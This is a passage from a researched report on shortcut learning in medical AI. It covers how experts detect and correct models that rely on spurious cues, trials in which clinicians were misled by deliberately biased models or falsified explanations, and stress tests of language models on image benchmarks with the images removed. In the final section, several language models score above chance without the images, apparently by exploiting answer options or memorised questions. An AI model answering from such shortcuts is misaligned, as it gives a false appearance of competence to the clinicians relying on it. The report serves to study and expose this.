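Schramowski and colleagues, whose team included plant scientists, applied the penalty to a real scientific problem, recognising sugar-beet leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, the crop's most destructive leaf disease. They stamped small discs out of leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and imaged them in visible light and part of the infrared on five consecutive days. This produced 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of infected ones. The team kept all images of each disc together in either the training data or the test data, so a network could not succeed by recognising individual discs.

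A network that used the full spectrum reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing gives 50%. The result was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Saliency maps showed that the network relied on the agar to identify infected discs, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

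A plant physiologist examined the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The software turned this rule into a mask for every image, and the team retrained the networks with the penalty, applying it to a coarse map inside the network instead of to single pixels. They also tested the full-spectrum network on images with everything except the leaf replaced by a uniform colour.

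| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full spectrum, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Full spectrum, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Full spectrum, average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered the network's score by 4 points on the original images, where the agar was a reliable cue, and raised it by 6 and 32 points on images with the agar removed. The 32-point gain probably overstates the benefit. No training image had a uniform background, and the uncorrected network's score depended heavily on which background colour the team chose, so part of its drop may be due to the unfamiliar background. Photographs of discs on another medium would have been a better test, but the team had none.

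The corrected network's saliency maps highlighted only the leaf, which suggested that the problem was completely solved. But its accuracy still fell from 95% to 87% or 82% when only the background changed. Either the network still responded somewhat to the agar, or the unusual look of the altered images also affected it.

Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network that used ordinary colour images never fully stopped relying on the background. They attribute this to the data. The corrected full-spectrum network mainly used wavelengths that the ordinary images did not record. A correction can only move a model to a better rule if the inputs contain enough evidence for that rule.

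The expert in this experiment had to make only one decision, which could be applied to every image because the leaf and the agar do not overlap. The study therefore did not test an expert correcting explanations case by case, and Schramowski and colleagues list the number of interactions a model would need as an open question.

A mask also restricts only where the model may look for evidence. The leaf mask would have allowed the network to use any difference within the leaf, including one caused by the lamps. Similarly, a mask around the optic disc would have allowed the glaucoma models to use the size of the visible disc, as they apparently did. An expert who wants to rule out a feature inside the permitted region needs another way to describe it.

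### Finding, labelling and correcting a cue

Reveal2Revise, the framework that Pahde and colleagues extended in 2025, represents cues as directions in the model's internal activations, as concept scores do. Reviewers find a suspicious cue, the software builds a representation of it, engineers correct the model, and the team tests it again, repeating these four steps if necessary. Pahde and colleagues tried the framework on four medical datasets, each of which also contained a planted cue.

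| Dataset | Size | Natural cues | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25,331 images | Plasters, rulers, skin markings, reflections | Black circle, as if from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| Digestive tract | 10,662 images | Insertion tubes, mainly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| Chest X-rays | 28,878 images | Pacemakers, mainly in patients with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of images of enlarged hearts |
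| Electrical recordings of the heart | 21,837 recordings | None examined | Constant signal in one channel, in 50% of recordings of one condition |

To find cues, the team clustered both saliency maps and the model's internal responses. Neither was enough alone. Rulers in skin photographs formed a clear group in the internal responses but were scattered across the saliency map clusters, because a ruler can appear anywhere in a picture. The planted signal in the heart recordings was so common that one method placed it in a large, normal-looking group, where a reviewer who examined only outliers would have missed it.

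The next step is to find every image that contains the cue. A cluster supplies a few examples, from which the software calculates a direction h in the model's activations. It then scores every image x by

s(x) = h · a(x),

where a(x) stands for the activations that the image produces. People check the highest-scoring images that do not yet have a label for the cue and correct the labels. The software recalculates h from the corrected labels, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. For rulers and pacemakers, the top of the ranking included images that contained the cue but that earlier annotators had missed.

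Ranking images this way could save a lot of work. If 200 of 10,000 images contained a ruler, someone checking them in random order would open about 50 images for every ruler found, but only one with a perfect ranking. Pahde and colleagues measured how well their rankings separated images with and without a cue, but not how many hours experts saved. Performance depended on which layer of the network supplied the activations. For example, pacemakers were detectable in late layers but not in early ones. The same directions can also produce masks automatically. This worked less well for the black circle because the networks responded mainly to its edge, so the masks left out the rest.

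The team then compared four corrections. The first was the penalty that Ross and colleagues had introduced. The second penalised sensitivity along the cue's direction, so it didn't need a mask. The last two removed the cue's component from the activations without retraining the network, either for every image or only for images that seemed to contain the cue. The table shows each corrected network's accuracy on images without the planted cue.

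| Correction | Skin | Digestive tract | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on masked pixels | 84% | 97% | Not tested |
| Penalty on the cue's direction | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Direction removed from every image | 82% | 83% | 72% |
| Direction removed only where the cue seems present | 87% | 97% | 81% |

The team did not test the pixel penalty on chest X-rays because the brightness cue has no specific location. Removing the direction from every image did the most damage, scoring about 14 points lower than the other methods on the digestive tract images. Such a direction rarely represents only the unwanted cue. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns in a skin lesion, which a network may represent in much the same way as natural variation in skin tone, so removing one can also remove part of the other.

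The corrections considerably reduced the cue's influence but did not eliminate it. Before correction, the skin network was 87% accurate on ordinary images and 28% accurate when every image had a black circle. It labelled 85% of the circled images of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma. Removing the direction only where the cue seemed present raised accuracy on circled images to 60%, still 27 points below the result without circles. On images of the digestive tract, the same method reached 92% accuracy with the timestamp, compared with 97% without it.

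Pahde and colleagues write that people must still decide which clusters are errors, check the ranked images and choose what the model should unlearn. They recommend a group of domain experts and developers for this work. Much of the experiment used planted cues or labels from earlier researchers, so it tests the correction methods better than it tests the experts' role.

### When only the explanation changes

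In the skin experiment, the concept score was a poor check on the correction. After the team penalised sensitivity along the cue's direction, the score showed no sensitivity to the circle, but saliency maps still assigned 42% of the evidence to the circle's area. The penalty had trained the network to be insensitive along a direction much like the one the score measures, so a good score was almost guaranteed.

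The original penalty has a similar gap, because it measures sensitivity only to slight changes around each training case. Suppose a model's output stays flat while the drain input is near 0, jumps at 0.5 and stays flat again up to 1. In the training data the input is always 0 or 1, so the measured sensitivity and the penalty are both zero at every training case. But erasing the drain changes the input from 1 to 0, which still changes the prediction. A saliency map based on the same rate of change could not reveal this problem, and experiments are needed to find out how often it occurs in trained networks.

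*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the saliency map directly, using a collection of 21,165 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, other lung infections or normal lungs. A second network learns to distinguish the classifier's saliency maps from outlines of the lungs, and the classifier learns to produce maps that the second network misclassifies as outlines. Segmentation software drew the outlines, so no radiologist had to mark anything. The paper reports that the maps focused more on the lungs and that predictions were more stable.

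One of their two main measures is the share of the map that falls outside the lungs, which is close to what the training optimised. The other tests behaviour by counting how often the prediction changes when the image's angle changes, but a model that used a marker in the corner could pass if the marker remained recognisable. Swapping the markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 detectors, would be more informative. A full outline of the lungs is also an odd target for a disease that affects only part of one lung.

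Misleading explanations matter because explanations affect how much people trust a model. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated AI learning a simple rule about black-and-white squares. All participants saw its predictions improve to 100% accuracy, but some also saw explanations that pointed to the wrong rule. Those participants trusted the AI significantly less than people who saw correct explanations or none. If a correction fixes the explanation but not the model's behaviour, it removes the kind of sign that made these participants cautious.

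The safest check is therefore to alter the cue and rerun the corrected model, as the tests with replaced backgrounds and pasted circles did. Ideally, developers should also alter cues they did not correct, in case the model now relies on one of them.

### How the methods compare

Researchers who introduce a correction usually test it on data that suit it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had only 800 training images. Each combination of label and cue, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, formed a group, and the cue matched the label so closely that the smallest groups contained eight images. The main measure was the average of the four groups' accuracies, which gives a rare group as much weight as a common one.

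One of the methods penalized the cue's direction, and another removed that direction from every image. Two others, Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, came from statistics and used no explanations. The first retrains only the last layer of the network, on equal numbers of images from each group. The second gives more weight during training to groups on which the model does badly.

In the fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, software alters each image until the model changes its prediction, and an expert, acting as teacher, judges whether the image now really belongs to the other class. If only the shortcut cue has changed, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. The expert does not need to name or outline the cue.

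The table shows the results for the two medical datasets. For the tissue slides, the task was to find breast cancer that had spread, and the cue was the colour typical of each hospital. For the ovarian follicles, the cue was size, which correlates with maturity but is not a valid criterion for it. Where a table cell has two numbers, the first comes from correct labels for the cue and the second from labels the researchers obtained by clustering saliency maps.

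| Method | Tissue, cue linked to both classes | Tissue, cue linked to one class | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Last layer retrained on equal groups | 63.2% | 81.8% / 77.5% | 82.7% / 76.1% |
| More weight on difficult groups | 72.6% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 79.2% / 73.5% |
| Direction removed | 72.1% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% |
| Direction penalised | 81.3% | 75.1% / 75.8% | 79.8% / 68.8% |
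| Altered images judged by a teacher | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

The method with a teacher came first in six of the nine settings. But it did not help on one version of the tissue data, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped develop this method, so an independent test would be useful. The follicle results are also imprecise, because the smallest group in the test data had about 12 images. One more correct answer there raises the average by about two points.

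The labels mattered about as much as the choice of method. In four of the nine settings, clustering did not produce labels good enough to use. In the other five, most scores were lower than with correct labels, and penalising the direction made the follicle model worse than no correction. The teacher's method avoids this problem but needs 4,000 judgments, because the software made four altered versions of each of the 1,000 training and validation images. At the pace of the dermatologists who audited the skin classifiers, that would take about 100 hours, although a yes-or-no answer should be quicker than their detailed notes. Human experts might also tire or disagree with each other. Delzer and Bender did not test how much that would matter, because their teacher was a model trained on balanced data.

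Developers also struggle to tell which correction has worked. With two validation images in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender had to choose settings on this basis and call the choice unreliable. A few dozen carefully chosen cases in which the cue doesn't match its usual label might help a hospital more than a better algorithm.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, had far more data, including 100,014 chest X-rays. They compared methods that split a network's internal representation into a part for the disease, z₁, and a part for the cue, z₂. The training loss becomes

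L = (error in predicting disease and cue) + λ · D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how much one part reveals about the other. On the X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. The simplest competitor was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations of disease and sex more often.

Methods of this kind improved classification when the cue was strongly linked to the disease in training. The best models combined rebalancing with a split representation, and did better than rebalancing alone with a similar amount of computation. Müller and Berens also found that some methods separated the two parts of the representation better than others, a difference that classification scores did not show. All these methods require a label for the cue on every training image. Hospitals routinely record sex, but someone would have to check each image for a chest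 drain and label it.

Most corrections lower accuracy on data that contain the original cue. The leaf network lost four points, and a network that recognised horses by a source tag fell from 78% to 73% after Schramowski and colleagues corrected it. This loss is expected because the shortcut produced correct answers on that data. It is a problem only if the model also does worse on cases without the cue, as happened when Pahde and colleagues removed a direction from every image.

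### Editing a model directly, and removing too much

Some models don't need an indirect correction. In a generalised additive model, each input has its own curve, and the prediction is the sum of the values read off the curves:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

A doctor can look at each curve and see, for example, that asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. GAM Changer, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2022, lets the doctor edit the curve and see how the predictions and accuracy change. Physicians helped design it and began using it to examine models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. The formal evaluation tested, with seven data scientists, whether the tool was easy to use and suited their work.

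An edit of this kind does exactly what the doctor specifies. If f₃ is flat, the asthma input no longer affects the score, and nobody has to infer this from a saliency map. But asthma may still affect the score through other inputs. If the model also includes asthma medication, the medication's curve may show the same misleading reduction in risk, and the doctor has to find and edit that too. The approach is also impractical for images, because a doctor couldn't interpret a curve for each pixel.

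Whether to flatten the curve depends on how the hospital uses the score. Patients with asthma have a low predicted risk because they receive intensive treatment, so the score is misleading when a hospital is deciding whom to send home. If the hospital only wants to forecast deaths under its usual treatment, the original curve is more accurate, and flattening it would remove valid information.

The same mistake is possible with masks. In the leaf experiment, the physiologist excluded the background but did not tell the network which parts of the leaf to use. The corrected network could still classify infected leaves without visible spots. If the physiologist had allowed only visible spots as evidence, the network would have lost this ability, which could be the most useful for catching the disease early. Schramowski and colleagues argue that when experts are unsure which reasons are right,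 ruling out wrong ones is safer than prescribing right ones.

Patient sex is harder to judge because its link with a disease may be partly biological. A method that separates sex from disease cannot distinguish the biological part of the link from the rest, so the expert has to decide before training whether sex should count as a cue. Ross and colleagues penalized the use of masked inputs instead of deleting them, partly because experts' marks may be imprecise. A model can then keep using a masked input if doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty, whether the input is valid evidence masked by mistake or a strong shortcut masked correctly. Schramowski and colleagues leave the effect of wrong feedback to further research. Their simulated annotator made no errors, and the masks for the planted digit patches were also correct.

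## Trials of whether clinicians and analysts notice a biased model

If a shortcut remains after training and testing, only the model's users can still catch it. They see its output for one patient or payment at a time, while they are making a decision. Researchers study this situation by giving people deliberately wrong advice or explanations and measuring how their decisions change.

Automation bias can be very strong in such experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

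| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group followed the wrong suggestions often enough to misrate more than half of the mammograms that came with them. The suggestions did not come from a real model, and an error rate of 30% would be high for a product in use. A model with a shortcut should be easier to catch in one respect, because its errors share a cause that an explanation might reveal.

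### A pneumonia score based on age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice a biased model. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states for an online survey of nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

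The first two cases measured the clinicians' normal accuracy without AI. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see saliency maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team made its maps with a model it had trained to predict age but presented to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The maps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and highlighted little in the lungs.

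Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows each change from this baseline with its 95% confidence interval.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

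A clinician would get about 73 of 100 assessments right alone, 62 with the biased model, and 64 with the biased model and its maps. The maps' improvement of 2.3 percentage points was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have slightly reduced accuracy or may have recovered more than half of the loss caused by the biased model, but the trial rules out a full recovery.

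The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that the clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. That is the error to expect from a model that gives every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score.

### Why the maps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen maps whose flaws they considered obvious, and had expected the clinicians to notice the flaws and stop relying on the model. One reason they didn't may be that reading a map takes two steps. The clinician has to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, which may not be where the disease is. Then they have to ask whether anything in that area could be evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour similarly said in the university's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

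Clinicians may also have good reason to ignore highlighting in areas that seem irrelevant. In the experiments with planted tags, even the maps of normal models partly highlighted tags that those models did not use. Someone who has seen many maps like this could easily assume that a highlighted collarbone is meaningless too.

A third possibility is that some clinicians understood the map and found it acceptable. Pneumonia is more common in old age, so fragile bones are weak evidence for it. But the clinician already knows the patient's age from the case description and would be counting age twice, as in the hip-fracture study.

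The trial cannot separate these explanations, because its main outcome was diagnostic accuracy. Some clinicians may have distrusted the map and still let the score influence them.

### Physicians who could check the outcomes

Doctors might notice a faulty model more easily if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

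The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | First experiment, "high" | First experiment, "low" | Second experiment, "high" | Second experiment, "low" |
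|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians withheld a useful drug from many "low" patients in the first experiment, and in the second they concluded that a useless drug worked. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or viewed AI more positively in general, were no more likely to follow its labels when deciding whom to treat.

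Part of the problem is that by following the labels, physicians lost the evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, which left about three untreated, too few to show how often people recover without the drug. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the average physician treated 11 of the "low" patients and left 19 untreated, with the same recovery rate in both groups, and still rated the drug at 47.

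Vinas and colleagues also consider that deferring to the label could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that the experiments cannot fully separate this explanation from bias, but argue that the ratings of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries.

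It is also unclear how much attributing the labels to an AI affected the results, because every physician saw labels attributed to an AI and none saw labels from a person. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version of the task that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. People may find it hard to give up any label they receive before they see the evidence.

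The conditions were unusually favourable in one way, since in practice doctors may wait weeks for an outcome or never learn it. But they were also harsh, because the physicians had no patient histories, test results or knowledge of the disease, all of which could help a doctor question a real model.

### Doses and faulty explanations

Many medical decisions have no agreed right answer, which makes bad advice harder to recognise. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For each patient, a doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI recommended, or the AI's doses with a list of the factors that most influenced them.

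The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted them by 70, which was not significant. The human and AI suggestions were real and differed in size, so the comparison does not prove that doctors trust an AI more than colleagues.

This study did not use a deliberately flawed AI, so it measures how much the AI influenced doctors, not whether they catch its errors. Several doctors commented that the factors listed in the explanations seemed physiologically implausible, which is the kind of suspicion an explanation should provoke. But the explanations made little difference to prescriptions overall, and doctors' ratings of their usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the AI.

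He, Ying and colleagues (2026) also falsified the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. Their doses differed from the one three specialists recommended by an average of 1.14 units at first, then 1.01, then 0.89. The last drop was not statistically significant, and the clinicians were seeing the same cases for the third time. Their confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5.

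In ten further cases, the team kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation so that it attributed the dose to the wrong factors. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense, and the clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for clinicians with one to three years of experience.

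The lower benefit scores are weaker evidence of gullibility than they appear, because the score combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who saw that an explanation was nonsense and rightly became less confident would also have scored lower.

A randomised trial with junior medical students gives clearer evidence of harm. Solan (2026) reports in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* that misleading AI explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

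### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Outside medicine, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied professional fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. An online retailer's model scored every order from 0 to 1,000. The system approved orders below 500 and rejected those above 617. Analysts reviewed the rest, about 15% of which were fraudulent. Three of the analysts judged 500 past orders under each of seven conditions. They could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

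The researchers did not measure success mainly by accuracy, because mistakes differ in cost. Their measure, percent dollar regret (PDR), is the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions:

PDR = Σᵢ [ Bᵢ · (β + δλ) + Mᵢ · α ] · vᵢ / Σᵢ Gᵢ · (1 + λ) · vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of order i. Bᵢ is 1 if the analyst blocked a genuine order, Mᵢ is 1 if the analyst missed a fraud, and Gᵢ is 1 if the order was genuine; otherwise each is 0. The customer's future business is worth λ = 3 times the order's value. A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability β = 0.5 and leaves for good with probability δ = 0.1. A missed fraud costs α = 3 times the order's value.

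Blocking a genuine $100 order therefore costs $80, and missing a $100 fraud costs $300. Suppose an analyst approves 100 such orders without looking, and 15 are fraudulent. The analyst is 85% accurate but loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000, a PDR of 13.2%. The real analysts were less accurate than this under every condition, but they lost less money.

| Analysts saw | PDR | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
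|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score explained by TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score explained by TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score explained by LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score with random factors | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score with irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

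The score made the analysts much faster without significantly changing the money lost. Adding explanations slowed them down again and had no measurable benefit, but the analysts said they were sure of more of their decisions, 27% to 36% with real explanations compared with 24% with the score alone.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to shortcuts. The "irrelevant" explanations attributed the score to things like the seconds on the order's timestamp. The analysts noticed that something was wrong. They rated the information as much poorer and were less confident than with real explanations, but their results hardly changed. That was reasonable, since the score still came from a working model and only the explanation was fake. If a model relied on timestamps, the analysts would have to distrust the score as well, and the experiment did not test whether they would.

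The trial had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the later results. The same three had taken part in an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021), *How can I choose an explainer?*, which reported that explanations improved accuracy. In that experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent, and the researchers counted every mistake equally. A hospital or bank that reads only one such study could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its own setting.

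### What other studies of explanations found

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. They rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the studies.

Clinicians generally liked the explanations, and 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust found an increase. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong output. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted the AI's output 86% of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because that output was wrong.

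The review's main result is that saliency maps and similar methods improve clinicians' opinion of a model but rarely improve their decisions. In one of the eight stronger studies, an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain, and 31% of the changes the maps prompted were wrong.

Explanations that make the clinician compare cases look more promising. One design showed similar past cases, and another presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. These were the two studies with positive results for safety, but they had only 16 and 10 clinicians. The strongest study in favour of counterfactual images had 118 participants, who were not experts. It was the largest study in the review, so the review does not include the much larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which had similar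 results for saliency maps.

### How far the trials apply to practice

The clinicians in the Jabbour trial reviewed cases online, so they could not examine the patient or order another test, and a wrong answer would harm nobody. Doctors in a hospital have more information and more at stake, but also less time, so the effect of a biased model there could be smaller or larger than in the trial.

The few studies in real clinics do not settle whether clinicians notice a biased model. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions and saliency maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. Doctors who ignore a model won't be misled by its shortcuts, but they won't benefit from it either. A study at three other centres found that a model with explanations significantly improved diagnosis.

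*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which intensive-care physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The physicians then received safe or unsafe AI advice with explanations. According to Ud Din and colleagues, they looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe. An explanation is unlikely to expose a fault if users give it no more attention when the advice is dangerous.

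Another objection is that most participants had no training in spotting shortcuts. The clinicians in the Jabbour trial were also relatively young (median age 34), and they treat patients for a living. Radiologists might have understood the maps better, but wrong suggestions badly misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

The most important difference is whether the experts were using a model or auditing it. The dermatologists who audited the skin classifiers compared hundreds of image pairs and had no patients to diagnose. Each clinician in the Jabbour trial saw only three biased cases and had to diagnose every patient. A high pneumonia score for one 85-year-old looks unremarkable, but the model's reliance on age becomes visible when someone lists many patients' scores by age.

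The physicians in the drug experiments saw 60 patients one at a time, without a running tally. A table of recoveries by label and treatment would have made the error much easier to see. These trials are therefore good evidence against relying on users to catch a shortcut while they work, but much weaker evidence about what they could find in an audit. Jabbour and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a passage quoted by McKnight's Senior Living, writing that "clinicians may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI" but can help people understand its limitations.

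### Warnings, training and a second reader

Warnings are the easiest remedy to provide, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 175 university students played clinicians and classified tissue samples by the colour of their cells. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third was told neither. Warning students about errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. But the students were mostly about 18, and they could check the AI's answers by comparing two colours, which is much easier than checking a chest X-ray.

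*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians working with real X-rays have followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Users cannot tell from a general warning which cases to doubt. In the planted-shortcut study, too, people rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and a score identifying the cue.

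Training does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, and this group did worse. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The course was also general. A better test for shortcuts would teach one group to recognise particular cues, such as a chest drain or signs of age, and then give both groups the same biased model.

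A second reader could help if they judged the case without seeing the model's output. Otherwise the same wrong score could influence both readers. The fraud study had a second reader of sorts, the senior colleague, but the researchers assumed that this person always decided correctly, so the study did not measure how many errors a real one would catch. It does show a weakness of letting the first reader choose which cases to refer. The analysts referred 5.9% of orders to the senior colleague when they worked without the score and 2.2% when they had it. If a model's shortcut makes the first reader more confident, the cases the model gets wrong may never reach the second.

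## Expert grading and stress tests of language models

Most of the models that experts have audited or corrected learned one task from one set of labelled cases. A general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text and often pictures, and its developer rarely discloses exactly which. A hospital that uses one cannot count how often a cue and a diagnosis occur together in the training data, or be sure whether that data included the exam questions it uses to test the model.

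A doctor can read a language model's written reasons without learning to interpret a saliency map, and reviewers can easily stress-test the model by changing the question.

### Removing the image

Researchers at Microsoft ran such stress tests on six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2. They released the results in September 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published them in June 2026. The questions came from six medical benchmarks, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, in which readers choose among several answers about a picture.

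On 743 NEJM questions, GPT-5 was right 81% of the time with the image and 68% without it. The score without the image doesn't necessarily reflect a shortcut, since the text often describes symptoms that point to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected by hand a subset of questions that require the image, on which guessing would score 20%.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered | Without image, four wrong options replaced |
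|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o scored so low without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want. The other four models scored well above chance. Their advantage over chance disappeared when the team replaced all the wrong options, so it must have come largely from the original set of options. The models may have seen these published questions during training, or the original wrong options may have been easy to recognise as wrong, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

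In another test, the team replaced the image with one that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The team attributes such drops to learned associations between pictures and answers. But the question's text stayed the same, and if it still fitted the original diagnosis, a careful doctor might have hesitated too.

Clinicians also rated what each benchmark measures on ten three-point scales, such as the number of reasoning steps and the visual detail required. They rated the NEJM questions as demanding in both reasoning and vision. Questions from the medical journal *JAMA* required reasoning, but most could be answered from the text, and GPT-5's score on them fell by only 4 points without images. A high *JAMA* score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a medical image.

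Such ratings cannot replace the test, because a clinician judges whether a person could answer without the picture. The models did better than chance even on questions that people had chosen because the picture was essential.

### Results on newer models

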